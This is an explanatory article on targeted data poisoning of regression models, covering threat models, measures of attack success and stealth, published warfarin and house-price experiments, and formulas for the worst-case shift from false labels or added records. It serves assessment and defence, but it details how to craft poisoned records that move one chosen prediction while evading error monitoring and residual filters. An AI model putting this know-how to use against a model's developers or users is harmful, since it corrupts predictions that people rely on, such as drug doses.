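# Targeted data poisoning of regression models

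## What the attack is and who could carry it out

A regression model predicts a continuous number from an input, such as a drug dose from a patient's age and genes, or a sale price from a house's size and location. It learns from past cases with recorded answers. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting those cases. In a targeted attack, the attacker corrupts a small part of them so that the trained model predicts a wrong number for one input chosen in advance, while its other predictions stay close to what they would have been.

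### How a regression model learns, and how a record can mislead it

Suppose an estate agency wants to price houses automatically. Each past sale becomes one training record, with features (floor area, number of rooms, location) and a label, the sale price. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), the first systematic study of poisoned linear regression, used a public dataset of this kind, with 1,460 houses and 81 features each.

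The simplest regression model is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and returns the sum as the price. Training sets the weights and the constant, usually by least squares. A record's residual is its label minus the model's prediction, and least squares minimizes the average of the squared residuals, called the mean squared error (MSE).

Take five invented sales, of houses with 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 square metres, at prices of 190, 230, 310, 350 and 420 thousand euros. Least squares gives the rule

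price = 10 + 2.9 × floor area (in thousands of euros).

The residuals are 6, −12, 10, −8 and 4, so the MSE is 72. Its square root, about 8.5 thousand euros, is a fair summary of the rule's typical error.

With one feature there is little room for mischief by chance. The real house data grew to 275 columns once Jagielski and colleagues had turned categories into yes-or-no columns, and with that many weights a model can start to fit accidents of the particular sales it has seen. Ridge regression holds the weights back by adding a penalty, so that training minimises

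MSE + λ × ½ (w₁² + w₂² + … ),

where the w's are the weights and λ is a number that the developer sets. A larger λ means smaller weights; λ = 0 brings back ordinary least squares. (LASSO, a close relative that appears in many of the experiments, penalises the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares.) The developer then checks the MSE on a separate test set of houses that played no part in training.

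Suppose an attacker falsifies one label, recording the house of 140 square metres at 370 thousand euros instead of 420. Retraining then gives price = 50 + 2.4 × floor area. The prediction for a house of 140 square metres falls from 416 to 386 thousand, as the attacker intended. But the prediction for a house of 100 square metres also falls by 10 thousand, and the prediction for one of 60 square metres rises by 10 thousand. One record in five is an enormous share, and one false label among 1,460 sales would have far less effect. The same pattern still applies, because every record helps to set the same weights, so changing one prediction tends to change others.

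### What the attacker is trying to do

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning and sorts the attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack, or availability attack, raises the error on all inputs until the model is useless. A targeted attack, or integrity attack, changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. A trigger-based attack, usually called a backdoor, makes the model respond to a pattern that the attacker later adds to an input, so the attacker must be able to change the input at prediction time as well as the training data.

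In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a common vocabulary for such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its glossary defines a *targeted poisoning attack* as a "poisoning attack that changes the prediction on a small number of targeted samples." This definition doesn't specify what happens to other predictions. Jagielski and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an integrity attacker causes specific wrong predictions and preserves the rest. The stricter version is the greater concern because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, indiscriminate attacks usually show up in the performance figures that developers already monitor, whereas targeted ones are "notoriously challenging to defend against".

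Indiscriminate and targeted poisoning are mathematically similar. Jagielski and colleagues (2018) write poisoning as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the developer trains the model's weights on the clean and poisoned records together. In the outer problem, the attacker searches for the poisoned records whose resulting weights do the most harm on a given list of inputs. The attack is indiscriminate if that list is a representative sample of houses and targeted if it holds a single house. Jagielski and colleagues noted this but tested only the indiscriminate version and left the targeted one to future work. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) also gives a formula that covers both but reports tests of indiscriminate attacks only. The figures in both papers, like most others in the field, therefore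 describe average damage, and an assessor cannot use them to determine how far an attack could move one chosen prediction.

### The choices an assessor has to fix

How vulnerable a model appears depends heavily on what researchers assume about the attacker, and their assumptions differ considerably. Together, these assumptions form a threat model. For regression poisoning, the main ones are what the attacker can modify, what they know, how many records they control and what they want.

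Carnerero-Cano and colleagues distinguish attackers who can change only labels, only features, or both. In the house example, a buyer and seller who declare a false price change a label, an owner who overstates the floor area changes a feature, and someone who reports a sale that never happened controls both. The fictitious sale also adds a record, while the false price alters one that would have existed anyway. An attacker might also get true records removed.

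Even an attacker who can choose the labels has to keep them plausible. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) restricted the attacker to labels within a valid range, because a room temperature of −400 degrees Celsius or an extreme dose would raise suspicion. If an independent body supplies the labels, as a land registry might supply prices, the attacker can change only the features. Researchers call this the clean-label setting. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they have mostly studied targeted attacks in this setting because an attacker who controls a classifier's labels can easily teach it a wrong answer by inserting several records with that answer. In regression, though, whoever contributes a record often contributes its label too (the clinic reports the dose, the sensor reports the reading), so the easier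 case, in which the attacker controls the labels, may well be the more common one.

**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features and the learning algorithm, and possibly the trained weights. Few real attackers know that much, but assuming they do is useful because it gives the worst case. The term "black-box" is used less consistently. Jagielski and colleagues use it for an attacker who lacks the training data but knows the features and the algorithm, and who can train a substitute model on similar data. Müller and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not even know what kind of regression the developer uses. Stating what the attacker knows is therefore safer than relying on the name. Keeping the training data secret is also an unreliable defense, since Jagielski and colleagues found that indiscriminate attacks prepared on substitute data mostly did about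 as much harm as attacks prepared on the real data, with some exceptions on the house-price dataset.

Cinà and colleagues add another item, which is whether the attacker knows in advance which inputs the model should get wrong. A targeted attack requires this knowledge, and it can be very easy to obtain. For example, a homeowner who wants a low valuation knows the features of their own house better than the model's developer does.

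**Budget.** The natural measure of an attacker's budget is the poisoned fraction, which is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of all training records. Some formulas in the literature divide by the clean records alone. If an attacker adds 365 records to the 1,460 houses, the poisoned fraction is 20%, but the ratio of poisoned to clean records is 25%. Jagielski and colleagues test poisoned fractions up to 20% and remark that researchers seldom consider more, since an attacker can realistically control only a small share of the participants in a crowdsourced dataset. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues disagree, at least for data from industrial equipment, where one weakness can give an attacker access to many devices at once. Both positions seem right for the systems they concern, which suggests deriving the budget from a list of who supplies which share of the data rather than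 from a customary percentage.

An attacker's goal may be to cause any error on the target, an error in one direction, or a particular value. A vandal may be content with any error. Someone who disputes a property tax bill needs the valuation to be too low, and someone who must stay below a tax threshold needs it to land just under a certain figure. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld et al., 2016) develops an attack with the third kind of goal, in which an adversary pulls a forecast toward a chosen series of values. The paper illustrates only the goal because, despite its title, the attacker alters the starting values that the forecaster feeds into a fixed model and leaves the training data alone.

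The assumptions of the three main regression studies differ on nearly every count except the aim:

| Study | What the attacker can do | What the attacker knows | Poisoned fraction | Aim tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Add records with any features and labels inside the normal range | Everything, or the features and algorithm plus similar data | 4% to 20% | Indiscriminate |
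| Müller and colleagues | Add their own records, with labels inside a plausible range | Only a smaller set of similar data | About 2% in the medical case study | Indiscriminate |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | Add records and adjust both features and labels | The data, features and model, but not the defence | Varied, including large fractions | Indiscriminate |

### Why a number is harder to attack than a class, and easier to falsify

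Most research on targeted poisoning concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), for example, an attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model puts the target into the class that the attacker picked. The attacker has to push the target across a boundary, but how far across does not matter.

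A regression model has no fixed boundary between a successful attack and a failed one. A valuation that is €2,000 too low and one that is €80,000 too low are both wrong, and whether either is a success depends on what the attacker stood to gain. So an attacker has to choose the size of the error as well as its direction, and an assessor has to decide how large an error would matter before asking whether anyone could cause it.

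To shift a prediction by a chosen amount, the attacker also has to set the false label carefully. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), which covers a trigger-based attack on linear regression, explains why. Under squared error, a poisoned record pulls on the weights in proportion to its residual, so the pull weakens as training brings the prediction closer to the false label. The attacker therefore has to set the label beyond the value they want. In the invented house sales, likewise, the attacker recorded a price of 370 thousand euros, but the prediction fell only to 386 thousand. To bring it down to 370 thousand, they would have had to record about 343 thousand.

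An attacker can often change a number slightly without making it look wrong. If a house sold for 420 thousand euros but is recorded at 405 thousand, the difference could pass for ordinary haggling, whereas anyone who looks at a picture of a stop sign can see that the label "speed limit" is wrong. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues base their attack on this. They argue that when an attacker can easily add records, falsifying many of them slightly works better than falsifying a few grossly.

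Because the attacker is free to set labels, they can also tune them. In an indiscriminate attack on LASSO with a poisoned fraction of 20%, Jagielski and colleagues compared a method borrowed from classification, which tunes only the features, with their own, which also tunes the labels. On house prices scaled to run from 0 to 1, the test MSE was 0.054 for the borrowed method and 0.369 for their own. Their method also judged its damage on different data, so the gain cannot be attributed to the labels alone. When they tuned the labels but judged the damage on the same data as the borrowed method, the MSE was 0.052.

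### Where poisoned records could get in

The most worked-out scenario involves medical data. Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range, since too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. A consortium of research centres has pooled patient records, which others have used to build models that predict the dose. Müller and colleagues counted 59 contributors to that dataset, so the average contributor supplied 1.7% of the records. One dishonest contributor would therefore control roughly the share of the data that they gave their attacker. When they added 2% of poisoned records, the average absolute dose error of the median model rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients with an acceptable dose (within 20% of the correct one) fell by about a fifth. One of the seven models, Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals, was barely affected. These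 results show that a single contributor's share can be enough to do harm, but because the attack was indiscriminate, they don't establish what the same share could do to one chosen patient.

Individuals, as well as institutions, can contribute training data. Jagielski and colleagues describe a future form of personalised medicine in which a model adjusts treatments using measurements that many participants send from their own devices. Someone who controls a few of the devices can send false readings, which then influence how the model adjusts other patients' treatments. Models that developers regularly retrain on incoming data are especially vulnerable, because the attacker can observe the model before contributing.

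In industry the weak point is more likely to be equipment. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point to sensors and internet-connected devices, which are easy to compromise and tend to come from a handful of suppliers. Devices from one supplier share vulnerabilities, so an attacker who has broken into one can take over many more with almost no extra effort. If a plant draws most of its training data from a single make of sensor, it is hard to justify assuming that an attacker can poison only a few percent of the data. Training data also come through partly trusted supply chains and automatic collection from the web. Müller and colleagues observe that an attacker can poison web data just by leaving false records where the collecting program will find them. If a developer hires an outside firm to train the model, that firm can tamper with the whole training process.

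Müller and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a malicious doctor or carer, a company that wants to damage a competitor's reputation, or a speculator who has bet on a fall in a company's shares. The company and the speculator would gain from visible failure, so an indiscriminate attack would suit them. Someone with a grudge against one patient, or a stake in one valuation, would want the model to appear to work normally, which fits a targeted attack.

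### Whether it has happened

There is no known real case of poisoning against a regression model. Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. The last two targeted classifiers. Cinà and colleagues give further examples, including search suggestions and image search, but none involves regression.

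INSS (2026), from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, places a "Warfarin regression poisoning case" alongside Tay and other real episodes, which may give the impression that it was a real attack. The warfarin attacks published by Jagielski and colleagues and by Müller and colleagues were experiments on research data, and they were indiscriminate rather than targeted.

The closest thing to a real precedent comes from farming. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two men from Springfield, Colorado, tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 to make them register too little rain, because federally funded crop insurance pays out when rainfall is low. They agreed to pay more than $6.5 million. The department's account mentions no trained model, so this was not data poisoning in the technical sense. But the men physically falsified sensor readings to shift a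 payment in their favour, and anyone who later trained a rainfall model on those readings would have trained it on false data.

It is debatable how reassuring the lack of reported incidents is. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, and that difficulty probably explains part of the lack. But a successful targeted attack on a regression model would produce one wrong prediction among thousands of good ones, and every regression model makes some wrong predictions without being attacked, so the attack could go unnoticed.

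## How to measure success and stealth

A targeted attack is meant to spoil one prediction and leave the rest alone, so judging it requires measuring how far the target's prediction moved, how much other predictions changed, and how unusual the poisoned records look. Average test error, which developers routinely monitor, is a poor guide to all three.

### How far the prediction moved

The prediction deviation is the poisoned model's prediction for the target minus the clean model's. In the invented house sales, the clean model predicts a price of 416 thousand euros for the house of 140 square metres and the poisoned model predicts 386 thousand, so the deviation is −30 thousand. The true price was 420 thousand, so the poisoned model's prediction is 34 thousand too low, but the attacker didn't cause 4 thousand of that error because the clean model was already too low by that amount.

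Some of the deviation may not come from the false label. Any extra record near the target moves the prediction a little, and a neural network trained twice from different random starting points gives slightly different answers even without poisoning. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) controls for this in a study of classifiers that read labelled table rows at prediction time instead of training on them. Alparslan replaced one to five rows with exact copies of the target carrying the wrong label, then repeated the run with the same copies carrying the true label.

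The same design works for regression. Suppose the attacker adds a sixth sale, a copy of the 140-square-metre house with a price of 370 thousand euros. The prediction for that house falls by 17.25 thousand euros. A copy with the true price of 420 thousand would have raised it by 1.5 thousand, so the false price lowers the prediction by 18.75 thousand relative to the true one.

There are three common units for a deviation. The first is the label's own unit, here euros. The second is a percentage of the clean prediction, and the third is a multiple of the residual standard deviation, which measures the model's ordinary error. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compute it as

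σ = √( sum of squared residuals / (n − p − 1) ),

where n is the number of training records and p the number of features. For the five clean sales, σ is √(360/3), or about 11 thousand euros. The deviation of −30 thousand is therefore −7.2%, or −2.7σ.

Expressing a deviation as a percentage of the clean prediction is misleading when that prediction is near zero. A grid operator might forecast a net load (demand minus local solar output) of 400 megawatts on a winter evening and 2 megawatts on a sunny spring day. A deviation of 10 megawatts is 2.5% of the first forecast and 500% of the second, although the operator has to correct for the same 10 megawatts. If the clean forecast is zero, the percentage is undefined. The percentage also depends on where the scale places zero. For a cold store with a clean forecast of 2 degrees Celsius, a deviation of 3 degrees is 150% in Celsius and about 1% in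 kelvin.

Percentage error can be the right measure for doses, because a dose of zero means no drug. In the warfarin data that Jagielski and colleagues used, a tenth of patients took 15.5 milligrams a week or less and a tenth took 52.5 or more. An error of 5 milligrams is 32% of the lower dose and under 10% of the higher one, and a clinician would presumably worry more about the error in the lower dose.

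Expressing the deviation in multiples of σ makes different models comparable and shows whether a wrong prediction would stand out from the model's usual errors. But a bad model has a large σ, so a harmful deviation can look small. σ should be computed from the clean model, because poisoning inflates it (from 11,000 to 18,000 euros in the house example). It is safest to report both the deviation in the label's own unit, because harm depends on that, and the multiple of σ. A percentage is useful only alongside the clean prediction.

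### What else moved

Side damage is everything the attack changes on inputs other than the target. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) covers attacks on a classifier's predictions for a group of similar inputs. It reports damage to the group separately from "collateral damage" to other inputs, with both measured on held-out test data. *CohortHijack* (2026), on software that labels cell types, counts changed predictions instead of errors. Its collateral flip rate is the share of evaluated non-target cells whose predicted label differs from the clean model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

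Counting changed predictions is a good idea for regression too, because a prediction can move while its error falls. The 60-square-metre house sold for 190 thousand euros. The clean rule predicted 184 thousand and the poisoned rule predicted 194 thousand, so the prediction moved by 10 thousand while its error fell from 6 thousand to 4 thousand. An assessor who looked only at errors would record an improvement.

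In regression, poisoning changes nearly every prediction slightly, so a count of changed predictions needs a tolerance. Workable measures are the average absolute change, the largest change, and the share of non-target predictions that change by more than an amount that matters in practice, such as 5,000 euros.

For ordinary least squares, a proof by Jagielski and colleagues implies that poisoning raises the MSE on the clean training records by exactly the average squared change in the predictions for those records. In the house example, the five predictions change by 10, 0, −10, −20 and −30 thousand. The average of the squared changes is 300, and the MSE against the true prices rises from 72 to 372. On new test data, the equality is only approximate.

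Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide the MSE by the average squared label to compare datasets. Adding a constant to every label changes this figure without changing how well the model fits, a weakness it shares with percentages. Some side damage is to be expected with linear models, so it is more useful to check whether the damage is large enough to notice.

### How unusual the poisoned records look

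Defenders can search for poisoned records in two ways, according to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. They can compare a record with the other records without using a model, for example by distance, or they can examine how the record relates to the fitted model, for example through its residual. An area of 140 square metres and a price of 370 thousand euros are each ordinary for a house, but the combination is suspicious, and a residual can show this.

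For their own attack, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use a score of the second kind. They take the clean fit, shift it up by σ and down by σ, and multiply the poisoned records' loss against the upper line by their loss against the lower one. For a single record with residual r from the clean fit, leaving out constant factors and the penalty on the weights, the score is

(r² − σ²)².

It is zero for a record exactly one σ from the fit, a typical distance for an honest record, and 64σ⁴ for a record three σ away. The attacker then maximises

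α × damage − (1 − α) × score,

after rescaling both parts to a similar size. At α = 1 only damage counts, and a low α produces records that blend in. The formula is a tool for steering an attack, and it makes an odd measuring instrument: a record lying exactly on the clean fit scores σ⁴, worse than one at a distance of σ, although no residual filter would object to it. For an assessor, the plain ratio r/σ is easier to read.

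Stealth also depends on which model is used to compute the residuals. Against the clean rule, the falsified sale has a residual of −46 thousand euros, or 4.2σ. But a developer who has trained on the false record sees only the poisoned rule, which that record has pulled towards itself. Against the poisoned rule, the falsified sale's residual is −16 thousand, or 0.9 of the new σ, and the largest residual, 20 thousand, belongs to an honest sale, the house of 100 square metres. Having only five records exaggerates the effect, but it shows why a stealth figure has to be reported with the model it refers to. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues score records against the clean model because they assume that defenders set their thresholds using clean data or a clean model. A developer who has neither will find the records harder to spot than such a score suggests.

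### Why the average error misses the attack

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 inputs, and its errors average zero with a variance of 1, so the clean MSE is about 1. An attacker moves the prediction for one of those inputs by 5, which is five residual standard deviations. If the target's residual was e, its squared error changes from e² to (e − 5)², an increase of 25 − 10e. Since e averages zero, the expected increase is 25. Averaged over the 1,000 inputs, this adds 0.025 to the MSE, or 2.5%.

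The MSE is an estimate, and another 1,000 inputs would have given a different value. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each squared error has a variance of 2, so the standard error of the MSE is √(2/1,000), about 0.045, or 4.5%. The attack increases the MSE by little more than half of that.

More generally, moving one of m test predictions by k standard deviations raises the MSE by a fraction k²/m, against a relative sampling error of √(2/m). With 1,000 inputs, k would have to be about 9.5 for the rise to reach two standard errors. A larger test set doesn't make the attack easier to detect. With 100,000 inputs, a deviation of five standard deviations adds 0.025%, against a sampling error of 0.45%. Mild side damage doesn't reveal the attack either. If each of the other 999 predictions in the smaller set also moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the MSE rises by only another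 1%.

This calculation favors the developer because it assumes that the target is in the test set. A homeowner who wants a low valuation probably owns a house outside the test set. The wrong valuation then adds nothing to the test error, and only the attack's damage to other predictions can raise it.

Alparslan's experiments provide evidence, though for classification. On average over 30 datasets, one false row among at most 2,400 flipped 53% of the targeted predictions that one model had previously got right, and 65% of those that another had. Performance on the remaining test rows hardly changed. When Alparslan trained conventional models on the same poisoned tables, the false row almost always flipped the prediction of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but hardly ever that of logistic regression, a linear classifier. This fits the idea that a flexible model can learn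 one false case without much change to its other predictions.

### Checks that see more

A better check is to measure errors close to the target. Suppose the attack also lowers the predictions for the 20 test inputs most similar to the target by one residual standard deviation each. This adds 2% to the overall MSE, which is again lost in the sampling error. But the average residual of those 20 inputs shifts by one standard deviation, while its standard error is 1/√20, or about 0.22, standard deviations. The shift is therefore about 4.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The average should use signed residuals, because poisoning tends to push neighbouring predictions in the same direction, whereas ordinary errors cancel out.

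The developer doesn't know the target, so they have to check neighbourhoods everywhere. Among 10,000 independent clean neighbourhoods, about 27 would exceed three standard errors by chance. The check also fails if the model is flexible enough for the attack to change the prediction for the target without changing those for its neighbours. Finally, the check needs trustworthy labels, and Müller and colleagues point out that a developer with only one dataset has to assume that any part held back for validation contains poisoned records too.

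Comparing the new model with an earlier one requires no labels. The developer runs both models on the same inputs and looks at the largest differences. If routine retraining usually shifts predictions by a tenth of a standard deviation, a shift of five standard deviations stands out, even though the MSE did not reveal it. The inputs can include every live case, not just the test set, so the comparison can cover a target that nobody thought to test.

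An earlier model is only a useful reference if it predates the poisoning. If each model is compared only with the last version, an attacker who contributes a few false records before each retraining could move the prediction in steps too small to notice, so it helps to keep one old model as a fixed reference. Predictions also change for legitimate reasons, such as a general rise in house prices or a new railway station that raises them sharply in one district. The comparison therefore gives the developer a short list of predictions to investigate, and someone still has to find out which records caused each change.

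### What the first large experiments measured

The two best-known sets of experiments on poisoned regression mainly report overall error. The attack in each is indiscriminate, meaning it is not designed to preserve any of the model's predictions.

Jagielski and colleagues attacked linear models on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices. Their strongest method starts with randomly chosen training records and gives each an opposite label. It then adjusts the records step by step to raise the error, retraining the model along the way. The team took 1,400 records from each dataset, used a third for training, and averaged the results over five runs. In the worst case, the poisoned model's MSE was 155.7 times the clean model's.

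Müller and colleagues needed much less information. They took records from a similar dataset, picked those whose labels could be moved furthest within the valid range, and set each label to the opposite end of that range without changing the features. They tested the attack on 26 datasets and seven kinds of model, with poisoned fractions of up to 10%.

| Study (all attacks indiscriminate) | Data and model | Poisoned fraction | Effect |
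|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | House prices, LASSO | 20% | MSE of 0.369, on labels scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Warfarin, LASSO | 20% | Dose changed by at least 139% for half of patients |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Warfarin | 8% | Dose changed by about 75% or more for half of patients |
| Müller and colleagues | 26 datasets, most of seven models | 4% | MSE doubled |
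| Müller and colleagues | Warfarin, median of seven models | 2% | Average absolute dose error up 29% |

The poisoned house-price model does worse than one that always predicts 0.5, whose MSE cannot exceed 0.25 when labels lie between 0 and 1. Any developer who tested the poisoned model would reject it. On the loan data, the step-by-step method reached an MSE of no more than 0.038 against LASSO at the same poisoned fraction. Jagielski and colleagues suggest this is because the loan records already scatter widely around a linear fit, which leaves false records less room to lie further out than honest ones.

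The paper says that at 20%, half of the warfarin patients had their doses changed "by an average of 139.31%", but its table of quantiles shows that this number is the median change. Half of the patients therefore had a change at least that large, and a tenth had one of at least 359%. The table also lists quantiles of the original doses, with a median of 30 milligrams a week. The patients at a given quantile of original dose need not be those at the same quantile of change, so multiplying 30 by 139% does not give any particular patient's change in milligrams.

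Sources also report the 2% result of Müller and colleagues in two ways. Müller and colleagues write in their abstract that the MSE "increases to 150 percent due to inserting only two percent of poison samples", and the abstract of the conference version by Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) has the same wording. An increase *to* 150% means one and a half times the clean MSE, but some summaries report an increase *by* 150%, which would mean two and a half times. The paper's other results support the smaller figure. Over the 26 datasets, the MSE of most models grew linearly with the poisoned fraction and doubled at 4%, so at 2% it would be about one and a half times the clean value.

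Müller and colleagues also tried a simpler attack by Jagielski and colleagues, which sets both the features and the labels of the false records to extreme values. With a poisoned fraction of 10%, a neural network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Müller and colleagues explain that nonlinear models can fit both the false records and the honest ones, because honest records seldom have such extreme features. The network may well have learned the false labels for extreme inputs, but the test set had almost no records there to show it. This apparent failure may matter more for targeted attacks, which aim for the same effect around one chosen input.

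The indiscriminate results give a lower bound on what a targeted attack could achieve. If a set of false records changes one patient's predicted dose by 75% while the attacker is trying to harm everyone, an attacker who cares only about that patient and doesn't mind ruining the other predictions could use the same records to get at least the same change. At a poisoned fraction of 8%, this applies to about half of the patients in the test by Jagielski and colleagues. Neither study measured how much of that change would remain if the attacker had to keep the other doses nearly the same.

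## Calculating the worst case for a linear model

The published attacks show what particular search methods achieved, and a better search might have achieved more. The possible effect of poisoning is less uncertain for linear models trained by least squares or ridge regression. An assessor can use a few formulas, without running an attack, to calculate the shift that false labels or added records cause at a chosen target and the smallest change in other predictions that must accompany it.

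### How much each label counts

In the invented house sales, the predicted price of a 140-square-metre house is a weighted sum of the five recorded prices, in thousands of euros:

−0.2 × 190 + 0 × 230 + 0.2 × 310 + 0.4 × 350 + 0.6 × 420 = 416.

These label weights depend only on the floor areas. Sales of similar houses have large positive weights. The smallest house has a negative weight, because a higher price at the small end flattens the line and lowers it at the large end. The label weights can also be used to calculate the effect of any false label without retraining. Recording the last sale 50 thousand too low lowers the prediction by 0.6 × 50 = 30 thousand, the same deviation that retraining produced earlier.

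The same holds for any number of features. Let X be a table with one row of features per training record and a 1 at the start of each row for the constant, and let X′ be the same table with rows and columns swapped. Ordinary least squares uses the matrix A = X′X. Ridge regression adds a term to the diagonal of A (nλ/2 in the notation used earlier, with n training records), usually leaving out the entry for the constant. Training multiplies A⁻¹X′ by the list of labels y to get the model's coefficients, meaning the constant and the weight of each feature. The prediction for a target with features x_t is therefore

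c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₙyₙ, where c_i = x_i′A⁻¹x_t.

The target's leverage is h = x_t′A⁻¹x_t. If a training record has exactly the target's features, h is the weight of that record's label. The 140-square-metre house has a leverage of 0.6, and the 100-square-metre house, in the middle of the range, has 0.2. Under ordinary least squares, the average leverage of the training records is the number of coefficients divided by n, here 2/5.

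### Changing existing labels

Suppose an attacker can move any k labels by up to D each, in either direction. Each label contributes to the prediction separately, so the attacker should choose the k records with the largest absolute label weights. To lower the prediction, they lower the labels with positive weights and raise those with negative weights. The largest possible shift is

D × (sum of the k largest absolute label weights).

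With D = 20 thousand euros, one false price can move the prediction for the 140-square-metre house by 12 thousand, two can move it by 20 thousand and four by 28 thousand. A fifth adds nothing, because the 80-square-metre sale has a weight of zero.

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, derived this rule, and they developed it further in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023). They were mainly concerned with honest data that might be wrong. If a company has underpaid women by up to $10,000 each, for instance, its salary records are one of many datasets that it might have had, and each would have produced a slightly different model. "Dataset multiplicity" is their name for this situation. A prediction is robust if none of the possible datasets would move it by more than a stated tolerance. The mathematics is the same whether an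 attacker or a biased manager changed the labels, and Meyer and colleagues prove that the calculated range is exact: no permitted set of changes goes beyond it, and some set reaches each end. (Both papers print the ridge term with a minus sign. It has to be a plus, since the penalty is meant to shrink the coefficients.)

Their version also lets the permitted change differ between records and can exclude some records altogether. The attacker then picks the records with the largest products of label weight and permitted change. An assessor who has listed the suppliers of the data can therefore run the calculation with only one supplier's labels open to change.

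The ranking also gives the smallest number of false labels that would achieve a given shift. The assessor goes down the list, adding up absolute label weights, until the sum reaches the shift divided by D. Meyer and colleagues prove that the shift and D affect this number only through their ratio. If changing a set of labels by $10,000 each can shift a prediction by $2,000, changing the same labels by $50,000 each can shift it by $10,000.

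They applied the method to a model that predicts people's incomes, trained on about 26,000 records from Wisconsin. For each person in the test set they asked whether the worst possible label changes could move that person's prediction by more than $2,000. These are targeted attacks on labels only, calculated separately for each target:

| Largest change to a label | 1% of labels false | 2% false | 5% false |
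|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0% of predictions movable | 3.4% | 15.9% |
| $4,000 | 8.8% | 15.8% | 85.8% |
| $10,000 | 30.4% | 96.4% | 100% |

A $2,000 shift in a predicted income may not matter much, but the ratio rule extends the table to larger shifts. According to the first row, an attacker who falsifies 1% of the labels by $20,000 each cannot move any tested prediction by more than $20,000. According to the second row, falsifying 1% of the labels by $40,000 each could move about one tested prediction in eleven by more than $20,000. Each target needs its own set of false labels, so one attacker could not cause all these shifts at once.

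The exact check is fast, taking 37 seconds for 1,000 people in the 2023 paper. A faster method bounds all the models that the false labels could produce, without looking at each target, but its bounds can be too loose to be useful, and most assessors have enough computing power for the exact check. A quick upper limit on the shift needs only the leverage, h. The squares of the label weights add up to at most h, so the shift cannot exceed D√(kh). For two false prices in the house example, this limit is 21.9 thousand euros, while the exact value is 20 thousand.

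Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use their method, but they expect little harm because it requires access to the full dataset and works best against one specific test point. The focus on one test point doesn't limit the harm when an attacker wants to change one specific prediction. The attacker also may not need the full dataset, because the label weights depend only on the features, and an attacker could estimate them from similar data.

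The method assumes that the attacker leaves the features unchanged and that the developer keeps λ fixed. It also requires the model's predictions to be weighted sums of the labels, with weights that do not depend on the labels, which excludes LASSO and Huber regression. For linear classifiers, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies the corresponding problem of finding the fewest label changes that put one test point in a chosen class. In one of its examples, relabelling two training images of the digit 0 as 4 makes the classifier misclassify another 0 as a 4.

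### Adding records at the target

An attacker who can contribute new records can give them exactly the target's features. Suppose they add m such records, each with a label that differs from the clean prediction by r. After retraining, the prediction has moved by s, which leaves each added record with a residual of r − s. Each of them contributes h times that residual to the shift, so s = mh(r − s). Solving for s gives

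s = mhr / (1 + mh).

*Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, by Li, Lai and Cui, gives an equation for the effect of adding one record with any features and label, from which the formula above follows. The formula also reproduces the earlier result for a sixth sale, where r = −46 thousand and h = 0.6, so the prediction moves by 0.6 × (−46) / 1.6 = −17.25 thousand. The same algebra with the signs reversed gives the effect of deleting a record.

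As the attacker adds copies, the prediction approaches the false label but never passes it. It gets halfway when m = 1/h. With ten coefficients and 1,000 training records, the average leverage is 0.01, so this takes about 100 copies. A model with more coefficients needs fewer copies. The house-price data used by Jagielski and colleagues have 1,460 sales and 275 columns. If none of the columns were redundant, ordinary least squares would have an average leverage of 0.19, and five or six copies would move the prediction for a house with that leverage halfway to a false price. A ridge penalty would lower the leverage, so the attacker would need more copies.

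If the attacker can choose the features freely and only the offset r is limited, placing the records further out in the same direction can cause a larger shift than copying the target, because records there have more leverage. The shift is largest when each added record has a leverage of 1/m, and it is then r√(mh)/2. This equals the shift from plain copies when mh = 1 and is larger otherwise.

### The least side damage

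An attacker can get the same shift at the target with more or less side damage, depending on how the coefficients change. Suppose the attack changes the coefficients by a list of amounts d. The prediction for an input x then changes by x′d, and the average squared change over all inputs is d′Sd. Here S is the second-moment matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of features over the inputs that the model will see. The attacker needs x_t′d = s. Among all changes that meet this condition, the one with the smallest average squared change is proportional to S⁻¹x_t, and its side damage is

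s² / (x_t′S⁻¹x_t).

As with the training records earlier, the MSE rises by exactly this amount if the clean coefficients minimize the MSE on those inputs. A clean ridge model's coefficients do not quite minimize it, so the figure is approximate for ridge regression.

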